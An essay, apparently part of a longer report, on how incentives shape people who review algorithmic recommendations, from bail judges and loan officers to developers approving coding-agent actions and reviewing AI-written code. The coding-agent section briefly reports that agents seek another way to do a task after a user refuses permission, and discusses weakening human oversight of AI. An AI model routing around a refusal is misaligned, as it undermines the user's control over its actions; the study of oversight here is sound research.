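Suppose a judge estimates that a defendant has a 30% chance of misconduct under lenient bail and counts the resulting blame as a loss of 10. The expected loss from lenient bail is 3. Harsh bail has a 50% chance of putting him in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 5, so its expected loss is 2.5 and the judge sets harsh bail. Now the legislature recommends lenient bail for people like him. Some of the blame for a bad outcome would fall on the legislature, so the judge's loss from misconduct drops to 7. The expected loss from lenient bail is then 2.1, and the judge releases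 him, although the judge's estimate of his risk is still 30%.

The highest risk this judge will accept has risen from 25% to about 36%, so the recommendation changes the decision only for defendants whose risk falls between those two levels. If the state puts the harm of misconduct at 7 on the same scale, it wants those defendants released. Without the recommendation, the judge would have jailed some of them despite agreeing with the state about their risk.

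Albright argues that a recommendation to be harsh makes judges less willing to be lenient, because they risk more blame if they ignore it. If that blame rose from 10 to 14, the highest risk a judge would accept would fall from 25% to about 18%. In Milwaukee, a person released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

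### New recommendations in Kentucky

Organisations usually introduce predictions and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed a decision. Kentucky introduced them separately. From March 2011 to June 2013 the state used the same points system throughout, which totalled a defendant's points on 12 questions about matters such as pending cases and past convictions. Scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of the defendant's booking, a court employee described the case to a judge over the phone. The employee could mention the risk level but did not give the points.

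In June 2011 a new law recommended lenient bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for the rest. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but before then judges had given lenient bail to only about a third of them.

If a recommendation only conveys a prediction, the law should have changed nothing, since judges could already learn the risk level. If it also reduces blame, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones. Albright found the second pattern in about 131,000 cases, with lenient bail rising by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk ones, from a base of 31%. Judges still set harsh bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended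 against it.

Albright then looked at defendants near the cut-off between 13 and 14 points. After the law, those just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Part of this gap had other causes, since defendants with 14 points were labelled "high" and more often had a past felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with 14 points who got lenient bail.

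A remaining difficulty is that the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing the predictions for the first time. Albright estimated how many by comparing the label's effect before and after the law at the lower cut-off, between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The label made a difference of 9.9 percentage points after the law and 7.9 before it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points, a rise of 30–40%.

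A second check used people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. A judge can see without a label that such a person is low risk, but the share of this group given lenient bail still rose from 66% by 14 to 15 percentage points.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The data cover less than three months before the law, so the earlier gaps at the cut-offs are noisy. The 80% figure assumes that judges relied on the levels equally at both cut-offs. In an earlier draft, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) put the effect on marginal cases at 50%. Albright's CV of December 2025 lists the paper as under revision for a journal, so the figures may change again.

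The judges' motive is harder to establish. They may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because they learned something from it about risk. The label "moderate" showed that a defendant was riskier than one labelled "low", but not whether the risk was 10% or 40%, and a law recommending release for all moderate cases could have persuaded judges that the true figure was small. The check on obviously low-risk people counts against the second explanation but not the first. Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal, such as reports that New York judges routinely said they had released people only because the law forced them to. An undated abstract of Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* refers more cautiously to "changing the cost of certain decisions".

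Elections provide a better test of the motive because they change the consequences of a mistake for a judge, but not the judge's values or information. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail decisions around competitive partisan elections. Just before a vote, judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, but they returned to their usual practice soon after the election. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often did little for public safety.

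### Doctors, juries and advice from AI

Judges worry about voters and newspapers. Doctors can also face lawsuits in which the patient's lawyer may be able to show that a computer had the right answer. More doctors could be in this position as AI use grows. Pennic (2026) reports in *AMA Survey* that over 80% of American physicians now use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, although many of those uses are unlikely to involve a diagnosis.

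Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results:

| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
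|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

Contradicting the AI raised the radiologist's chance of losing in court much more than agreeing with it lowered that chance. If blame is proportional to the chance of losing, and missing a bleed without AI carries a blame of 10, the blame becomes about 9 when the AI also missed the bleed and about 13 when it found it. Suppose that the time and trouble of ordering another scan are as bad for the radiologist as a blame of 0.5. Without AI, she would order one whenever she put the chance of bleeding above 5%. If the AI had flagged the scan, she would order one whenever she put the chance above about 4%. This change is in addition to whatever she learns from the flag, and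 it would happen even if she thought the AI was useless.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later study in which the same researchers compared two ways of working. In both, the AI flagged the scan, the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleeding, and the patient suffered the same harm. Nearly 75% of the 282 mock jurors thought she had failed in her duty of care if she had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand.

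Grayson Baird, a co-author, says that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are so serious that radiologists have an incentive not to, and that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests. A hospital that buys an AI system to reduce unnecessary follow-up could therefore end up doing more of it.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked whether the same thing happens in Germany, where courts appoint medical experts whose opinion usually decides the matter. In 2023 and 2024 they gave American adults, German adults and German physicians a story about a patient with ovarian cancer whom a chemotherapy dose had harmed. The dose was either standard or non-standard, and the doctor had either followed the hospital's AI system or gone against it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed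 that other careful doctors could have made the same decision. Each row below compares doctors who gave the same dose:

| Who rated the decision | Dose given | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| American adults | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Non-standard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
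| German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults | Non-standard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

The AI's support raised the rating in every row, though chance could explain the difference for German physicians judging a standard dose and for German adults judging a non-standard one. The increase was largest when German physicians judged a non-standard dose, the kind of decision a doctor would find hardest to defend alone.

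Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that a doctor who wants to limit the risk of a lawsuit has a strong incentive to follow AI advice that matches standard care. When the AI recommends non-standard care, following and rejecting its advice look about equally reasonable, so the doctor has more freedom. The study used a single invented case, and the physicians came from academic hospitals and had less experience of court work than real expert witnesses. All the patients in these experiments came to harm, so the results show who gets the blame after a bad outcome but don't measure how often one occurs.

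None of the experiments measured what doctors do with their own patients. Interviews suggest that doctors see legal risk both in following an AI's advice and in rejecting it. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), every physician worried about colleagues relying on an AI without thinking, which could be negligent. One also worried that a written record of accepting or rejecting its advice might affect their liability. A psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected to be at fault if they trusted the AI and a patient died. The mock jurors judged a doctor in that position less harshly than the psychiatrist feared.

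Real cases are only beginning to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 article by Sokol. He reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. Doctors and their insurers will know more about the consequences of disagreeing with AI once courts have decided some of these claims.

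### Loan officers who changed the numbers

Pay gives a reviewer a more direct stake. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) reports on a controlled experiment in which a lender moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume of loans they made. Originations rose by 31%, the average loan grew by 15% and the default rate rose by 28%. The officers gained more influence over which loans went through, but their recommendations did not become more informative.

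A bank might try to prevent this by taking the decision away from its staff. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines 242,011 consumer loan applications from May 2008 to June 2010 at a large European bank that had done so. A loan officer entered the customer's details, and a model returned a credit rating from 1 (best) to 24. The system rejected any application rated worse than a cut-off. The officer could not override the rejection but could change the details and ask for a new rating.

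The loan officer's bonus could add up to 25% to her fixed salary. It depended on how much she lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. The fee for getting a loan through was about 20 times the extra fee for a rating one step better, so getting applications past the cut-off mattered most. The bank also ranked its loan officers against each other every week. In January 2009, during the financial crisis, it tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the loan officers' targets unchanged.

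Only the last attempt went into the bank's official records, which deleted the earlier ones. A single risk-management system kept them all, and loan officers generally did not know about it. The researchers used it to reconstruct what happened to an application for €4,000 on 4 May 2009:

| Attempt | Monthly income | Existing debts | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
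| 2 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passes, but the officer does not go ahead |
| 3 | €1,950 | €19,000 | Worse than 11 | Fails |
| 4 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Officer books the loan |

The official record would have shown a customer with debts of €10,000, an acceptable rating and no override, since none had taken place.

Loan officers made an average of 1.83 attempts per application. Before 2009, applications first rated 14, which just passed, averaged 2.09 attempts, while those first rated 15 averaged 3.23. After the bank moved the cut-off, the jump in attempts moved to the new cut-off, between 11 and 12.

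Repeated attempts might have been honest corrections of typing errors, so Berg and colleagues compared default rates. Among loans that ended exactly at the old cut-off of 14, 12.15% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of those with one or two. At the new cut-off of 11, the figures were 10.11% and 7.83%. Away from the cut-offs, where an officer had nothing to gain, the number of attempts made no significant difference to default rates.

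Other details also suggest manipulation. Loans defaulted more often when the attempts followed each other quickly, which left little time for checking. Defaults also rose when officers had reduced a customer's costs or debts. An officer can leave out a debt without paperwork, while extra income needs a supporting document. If officers had adjusted the figures because they had private information that a customer was more reliable than he looked on paper, their loans should have done well.

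In the published version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) report that manipulation was widespread and that loan officers with poor sales did more of it towards the end of the year. They estimate that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. The data are more than 15 years old and come from one bank, but the same opportunity for manipulation exists wherever the person who wants a particular answer also supplies the facts.

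### Store managers who moved their orders

A supermarket's ordering system recommends to a store manager how much of each product to order and when. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2007) studied five stores of one chain where managers were free to change these recommendations. Across 19,417 product-store combinations, the managers consistently brought orders forward from busy days to quiet ones.

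A manager who moves orders to quieter days seems to be making life easier for the staff who unpack the goods, but the change can also save the company money. The system minimised costs without counting the labour of putting products on shelves, which the company pays for. Suppose the system orders 300 cases for Friday and 100 for Monday, and the staff can shelve 200 a day without overtime. The manager moves 100 cases from Friday to the Monday before. If it costs 2 cents a day to keep a case in the store, the four extra days cost €8. If shelving a case in overtime costs an extra 30 cents, the move saves €30. The company is €22 better off, but the move would count as an €8 loss in the system's calculation.

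The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that managers were improving on the system in this way, and also by keeping products in stock that would otherwise have sold out. Their changes to orders were related to practical matters such as the available shelf space and the size of a case relative to daily sales. The published version, *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, reports the same finding. The orders cannot show whether managers wanted to save the company wages or to have a quieter Friday, but both motives lead to the same change, so the motive made little difference to the chain in this case.

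The managers did not find the best solution, however. The researchers built a method that learned from the managers' changes and applied them to the system's advice. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock. The algorithm's objective should therefore have included some of what the managers were doing by hand.

### Overriding, obeying and changing the input

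Each of these interests can push a reviewer in more than one direction, depending on what the algorithm recommends and what the reviewer can change.

| Interest | Overrides the recommendation | Follows it | Changes the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blame | When it asks for a visible risk and offers too little cover, as for Kentucky judges who still set harsh bail | When it would be hard to defend ignoring it, as for judges before an election | Possible if the reviewer enters the facts, but these studies did not find it |
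| Earning more | When it would cost a fee and the reviewer has discretion | When it earns the fee | When it would cost a fee and the reviewer cannot override it, as at the European bank |
| Saving work | When following it creates work, as for store managers | When checking or changing it takes more effort than accepting it | No evidence in these studies |

Fear of blame pushes reviewers to follow the algorithm more than the other two interests do, because they can point to its recommendation afterwards. This suits the organisation when the recommendation is right, but it removes much of the value of having a reviewer when the recommendation is wrong and she needs to disagree. Pay can push either way. A loan officer on commission wants an approval whatever the model's recommendation, and will follow or override it to get one.

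Whether a reviewer can manipulate the input depends on who supplies the facts. In Kentucky a court employee calculated the risk score before the judge heard about the case, so the judge could only accept the recommendation or override it. Virginia's probation officers and prosecutors filled in the worksheets themselves, so they had more opportunity to manipulate the input, but apparently did not. The bank's loan officers had both the opportunity and an incentive, with a weekly ranking and a fee at stake.

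## Reviewers who agree without checking

The supermarket managers saved work by changing the system's orders, but for most reviewers approving is less work than changing anything. A benefits officer with 60 claims in her queue can accept the software's recommendation on each one with a click. To reject it, she has to read the file, write down a reason and perhaps defend it to a supervisor. Her office wants her to scrutinise each claim, but she wants to finish the queue, so she agrees with the software.

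Not all reviewers who agree without checking have automation bias, which means trusting software too much. An officer with automation bias might think the software is right 99.9% of the time when the true figure is 95%, and she might start checking if told. An officer who wants to finish the queue may know the true figure and still decide that checking is not worth her time.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who split limited time between working carefully on each project and finishing more projects. As the AI improves, workers who judge it correctly spend less effort on each project, and total performance rises. Workers who overrate it cut their effort too far, and over a certain range a more capable AI makes total performance worse. Telling workers how good the AI is would correct this. But even workers with accurate beliefs may not do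 what is best for the firm, because the firm pays for the AI and they do not.

### When a check is worth the trouble

A reviewer who considers only her own costs and benefits will check a case if

$$p\,r > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the recommendation is faulty, $r$ is what she gains by catching a fault, and $c$ is what the check costs her in time and effort. The gain could be a bonus, a supervisor's praise or relief at avoiding a complaint. If the cost is 1 and 10% of recommendations are faulty, the reward has to be more than 10. If the software improves until only 1% are faulty, it has to be more than 100. Both figures assume that a check always finds the fault. If it finds only half of them, the rewards must double.

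The office does a similar calculation, but it bears the whole loss from a fault. Suppose a wrongly decided claim costs the office 500 and the officer gains 20 by catching one.

| Fault rate | Reward the officer needs | Does she check for 20? | Saving to the office from a check | Is the check worth its cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | Yes | 50 | Yes |
| 1% | 100 | No | 5 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | No | 0.5 | No |

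The office and the officer disagree about checking only when the fault rate is between 0.2% and 5%. Above 5%, both want the check. Below 0.2%, neither does, so agreeing without checking is sometimes the right policy for the organisation too.

Within that range, better software can leave the office worse off. At the old software's fault rate of 10%, the officer checks every claim and catches every fault, so the office pays only 1 per claim for her time. At the new software's rate of 1%, she stops checking, and the office loses an average of 5 per claim. This result depends on how good her checks are. If they missed one fault in ten, the old software would cost the office 6 per claim, slightly more than the new software.

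Economists noticed this tension before the current generation of AI. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) describe an organisation that has to weigh an AI's better-aligned choices against the need to keep a person motivated to learn about the case. In Dell'Acqua's formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a more accurate algorithm can be a worse partner than a less accurate one, because the person working with it makes less effort.

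### The contracting paradox

The office could pay the officer 100 for every fault she catches. At a fault rate of 1%, this would cost about 1 per claim on average. But the office would have to know that the software was wrong and that she corrected it. If it can see only whether the final decision was right, and pays her for each correct one, she still needs 100 per correct decision to make checking worthwhile. The office would then also pay her for the 99 claims in 100 that would be decided correctly without her check, so it would spend about 100 per claim on a check that saves it 5.

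Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. They consider AI that fails rarely but unpredictably. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm may respond by delaying its use of advanced AI, letting the AI work alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It may do so even when a person and an AI together would produce the best result. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon warns that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better."

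Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version and treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. In their model the AI makes an error with probability $p$. The reviewer chooses a level of effort $e$, which costs her $c(e)$, and catches an error with probability $q(e)$. The final answer is right with probability

$$1 - p\,(1 - q(e))$$

If an algorithm is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who always agrees with it is right 99% of the time. Reviewers paid for accuracy can therefore raise their accuracy by at most one percentage point by checking.

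If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers and the reviewer is neutral about risk, keeping her effort above any fixed level requires an expected payment of at least $C/p$, where $C$ is a constant and $p$ is the error rate. Yin and colleagues also considered every other rule based on accuracy, such as a bonus for a perfect batch, provided that more correct answers never reduce her pay. The required payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer, but for a risk-neutral reviewer the minimum they prove grows only with $\log(1/p)$. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the first minimum rises tenfold and the second doubles. Another accuracy-based rule might therefore cost much less than proportional pay, though the proof does not show that such a rule exists.

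These results assume that the reviewer cares only about her pay and her effort, that the organisation cannot see her effort, and that it never fines her. They also assume that she knows how often the AI is wrong, which rules out automation bias. A doctor who would be ashamed to sign an unread report, or who fears a lawsuit, has reasons to check that the model leaves out. Wharton advises managers that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but the theory assumes it without testing it.

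The difficulty is also smaller if reviewers can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose that 20 claims in 1,000 are faulty. If the faults could be anywhere, the officer needs a reward of 50 per fault, and catching them all takes 1,000 checks. If she knows that all 20 are among 100 claims from people with foreign pensions, she needs a reward of only 5 per fault, and 100 checks are enough.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors among the real cases and paying a bonus for catching them. In their simplest example, the reviewer's effort equals the share of planted errors multiplied by the bonus. Planting errors in 5% of cases with a bonus of 10 gives an effort of 0.5, so she catches half of the AI's errors however rare they are. Their experiments, which used survey and protein data, assumed that reviewers respond to payment in this way, so they do not show how real reviewers would behave.

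### Paying people to decide for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, did test payments on people. Their explanation of why people rely too much on AI starts with a fully rational person who can either accept the AI's answer or work out her own. She accepts the AI's answer if

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

where $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the chances that the AI and the person are right, $\lambda$ is the cost of her effort, $\gamma$ is the reward for a correct answer and $\beta$ is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose she would be right 80% of the time, the effort costs 1, and the reward and penalty add up to 10. She will accept the AI's answer as long as the AI is right at least 70% of the time. She knows that she would do better herself, but the extra accuracy does not repay the effort. Better explanations of the AI's answer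 would not change her mind unless they also made the work easier.

The researchers recruited 180 people in the United States and gave them five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, then chose to accept the answer or classify the image themselves. The researchers picked ten images on which people tended to beat the AI, ten on which the AI tended to beat people, and ten on which the two did equally well.

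Each participant worked under one of three payment schemes, each paying at most £1.80. The baseline scheme paid 6p for each correct answer. The static scheme paid 3p, plus a bonus of 3p if the participant had chosen to classify the image and got it right. The dynamic scheme also paid 3p, but its bonus was 6p and applied only to images where the AI was not confident.

| Result | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
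|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to classify, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI tends to beat people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |

The static bonus led to gaming because it paid people for choosing to classify an image, whether or not they thought about it. A participant who was sure the AI was right could double her pay for that image by clicking "solve" and entering the AI's answer from memory. Some participants said they did this. The 45.4% figure may also include people who classified the image honestly and reached the same answer as the AI.

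The dynamic bonus made copying less attractive because it was available only when the AI was more likely to be wrong. Participants accepted the AI's answer on 10% of the images that carried a bonus and 45% of the rest. But the bonus increased their mental workload, and they completed about 7% fewer images than the baseline group. Multiplying images completed by accuracy gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 in the baseline group and 17.0 with the static bonus. An organisation with a queue to clear might therefore prefer the baseline to the dynamic bonus.

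The accuracy results are also weaker than the paper suggests. The differences in overall accuracy are about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, but the paper reports values of 5 and 6. The analysis seems to have counted the statistical weights as extra participants. Even the gain of about 7 points on the images where people tend to beat the AI, a quarter of a standard deviation, could be due to chance. But the fall in reliance is more than one standard deviation, far too large to be due to chance.

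The three groups saw the same AI and the same confidence ratings, so the fall means that much of the baseline group's acceptance must have been a response to the payments and not just a belief that the AI was right. The baseline group was not especially gullible, since it accepted the AI's answer on only 22% of the images where people tend to do better than the AI. The task was short and only pennies were at stake, so the experiment cannot show how a salaried caseworker would respond.

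### Approving the actions of coding agents

Software developers who use coding agents now have to check an AI system's proposed actions many times a day. A coding agent writes code and takes actions such as running commands, reading files and installing software. Many agents ask for permission before they act, and the developer approves or refuses.

Users approve 97% of the permission requests from Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). This rate alone doesn't show how carefully users check, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. In Anthropic's own testing, as reported by the software blog Hyrax, people stopped a dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier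 stopped 89%. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the requests with that classifier, so it had an interest in manual approval comparing poorly.

The decline within a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. People could also have reasoned that after 50 harmless requests the next one was probably harmless too. But even at the start they missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands, so fatigue cannot be the main reason for the misses.

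Users do look closely at some things. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, but only 3% of its permission requests. If these rates roughly match how often there is something worth rejecting, and both checks cost 1, a developer needs a reward of about 2.6 to read a plan and about 33 to study a permission request. (The comparison is rough, because a developer who does not read a request cannot find a reason to reject it.)

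Checking a permission request can also be hard work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, so the developer would have to open the script and read it. Refusing may not stop the agent either, since, according to *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), agents look for another way to do the task after a refusal. Users have less reason to check carefully when checking takes more effort and refusing may achieve less.

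Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. These developers apply their care to the code, which their colleagues will see, but the effects of an action, such as a command that exposes a password, may never appear there.

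Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Ignorance of the risk therefore does not explain the habit, although the correlation may arise because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and other suspect responses, and did not aim for a representative sample.

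Whether any of this is goal divergence depends on who bears the loss. A developer who clicks through requests on her own laptop risks her own files, and may have decided that the time saved is worth it. If she works for a company, a leak may harm its customers while she gets the credit for finishing early. The log of approvals would look the same in both cases. *Let the Agent Do It* warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An organisation that relaxes its permissions because staff have always approved requests may be relying on approvals that staff gave without considering them.

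### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

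The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. By then about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, partly because more people were submitting them, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to review.

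Over the study period the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Applied to the growth in volume, these percentages give the following picture for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
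| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| **All pull requests** | **100** | **310** |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number approved without comment. The time for careful review seems to have stayed fixed while the queue grew. The company's target counted the changes developers merged but not the reviews they did for colleagues, so a developer who spent an afternoon reviewing someone else's code fell behind on her own target. However, He and colleagues did not ask reviewers about their motives, and the company's growing use of automated review is another possible explanation. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, and a person may reasonably do less when a program has already checked the code.

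The quality measures barely changed. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Many of the old reviews may have found little, the AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or some faults may not yet have come to light.

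The data do not distinguish between these explanations, because the measures miss defects in changes that nobody reversed, service failures and code that has become harder to maintain. The data also do not record how long reviewers spent reading a change, so a silent approval may follow careful study of good code or no study at all. Code review also teaches colleagues how the product works, and a loss of that learning would not show up as a reversed change. The company was unusually favourable to AI and put no limit on its developers' use of it, so the doubling is better read as an upper limit than as a typical result.

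## Changing the recommendation to steer the reviewer

Virginia's judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders whom the state's score recommended for diversion. A state that finds its judges too strict might be tempted to change the score so that it rates every offender as slightly safer than he is. Judges applying their usual standards would then divert more offenders without losing any discretion.

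Cowgill and Stevenson (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Social Engineering* that changing a recommendation to steer the reviewer tends to fail. When an organisation alters predictions to express a policy preference, the predictions lose information, and decision-makers may start to ignore them. The method is especially weak when the problem is what decision-makers want, since a prediction can only change what they believe.

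### Ten points off the risk score

Suppose a court sees equal numbers of defendants with a 20%, 35% and 50% risk of offending. A judge releases anyone whose risk she puts at 30% or less. The designer of the risk score wants her to release anyone with a risk of up to 40%, and so subtracts 10 points from every score.

| True risk | Reported risk | Judge who trusts the score | Judge who knows about the 10 points | Judge who ignores the score |
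|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | Releases | Releases | Detains |
| 35% | 25% | Releases | Detains | Detains |
| 50% | 40% | Detains | Detains | Detains |

A judge who trusts the scores does what the designer wanted. A judge who knows they were lowered by 10 points adds the points back and decides as she would have with unaltered scores, so the designer gains nothing.

A judge who suspects a change but does not know its size is in a worse position. A reported risk of 25% might be a true risk of 25%, 35% or 45%. If she ignores the score, she knows only that the average defendant has a 35% risk, so she detains everybody. The designer, who wanted more releases, gets fewer than an unaltered score would have produced.

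Ignoring the score is an extreme response. Suppose she expects an average cut of 10 points but thinks the cuts vary between defendants as much as the true risks do. The standard formula for noisy measurements implies that she should give the score half its usual weight. She would then estimate the safest group's risk at 27.5% and still release them. If she thinks the cuts vary three times as much as the true risks, the weight falls to a tenth, and she would estimate the same group's risk at 33.5% and detain them.

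### Why precise scores stop being believable

Models of this kind are based on *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In that theory, an adviser who knows a fact sends a message to someone who does not, and that person then makes a decision that affects them both. If the two want different decisions, the adviser cannot credibly send a precise message.

Suppose a judge decides how closely to supervise each defendant, on a scale from 0 to 100, and wants the level to match the defendant's risk. The designer wants it to be 10 points lower. If the judge believed precise scores, the designer would report a risk of 40 for a defendant whose risk is 50, so she has no reason to believe them.

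The judge can believe a vaguer message. Suppose every risk from 0 to 100 is equally common and the algorithm reports only "below 70" or "above 70". The judge sets the level at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 or 85. For a defendant with a risk of exactly 70, the designer wants 60, which is 25 points from both. The designer prefers 35 for anyone safer and 85 for anyone riskier, so the designer has no reason to lie.

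If each side's losses grow with the square of the distance from the level it wants, a 10-point disagreement allows at most two categories, a 5-point disagreement three, and a 1-point disagreement seven. If they disagree by 25 points or more, the judge can learn nothing from the score. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum* (2021) repaired the original article's proof and confirmed the theorem. In the laboratory, *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (1995) also found that messages became less informative as the two sides' preferences diverged.

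The theory assumes that the designer can choose each message freely. An organisation can avoid this problem by publishing its formula and letting outsiders check that the software follows it. The judge then has reason to trust a precise score even if she dislikes the designer's goals.

### An arms race over one number

A reviewer is easier to steer when she doesn't know it is happening. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) describes a loan manager who treats an 80% chance of repayment as if it were 67%. An algorithm that has learned this habit can report 94% when the true chance is 80%, and he then acts as if the chance were 80%. The algorithm may not need to experiment on him, because it can learn how he responds from a period of unaltered scores, provided that some applicants he could not tell apart had different scores. Steering still fails if the designer wants a decision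 that he would not make at any score.

Xu and Dean then let the reviewer find out. Take a lenient judge who acts as if everyone's odds of returning to court were twice as good as they are. The designer wants her to act on the true odds. The two sides take turns to adjust, each looking only at the current round. For a defendant with a true 50% chance of returning, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Who adjusts | Reported chance | Chance the judge acts on |
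|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody yet; the score is honest | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | Designer | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | Judge | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | Designer | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | Judge | 20% | 67% |
| 6 | Designer | 11% | 50% |

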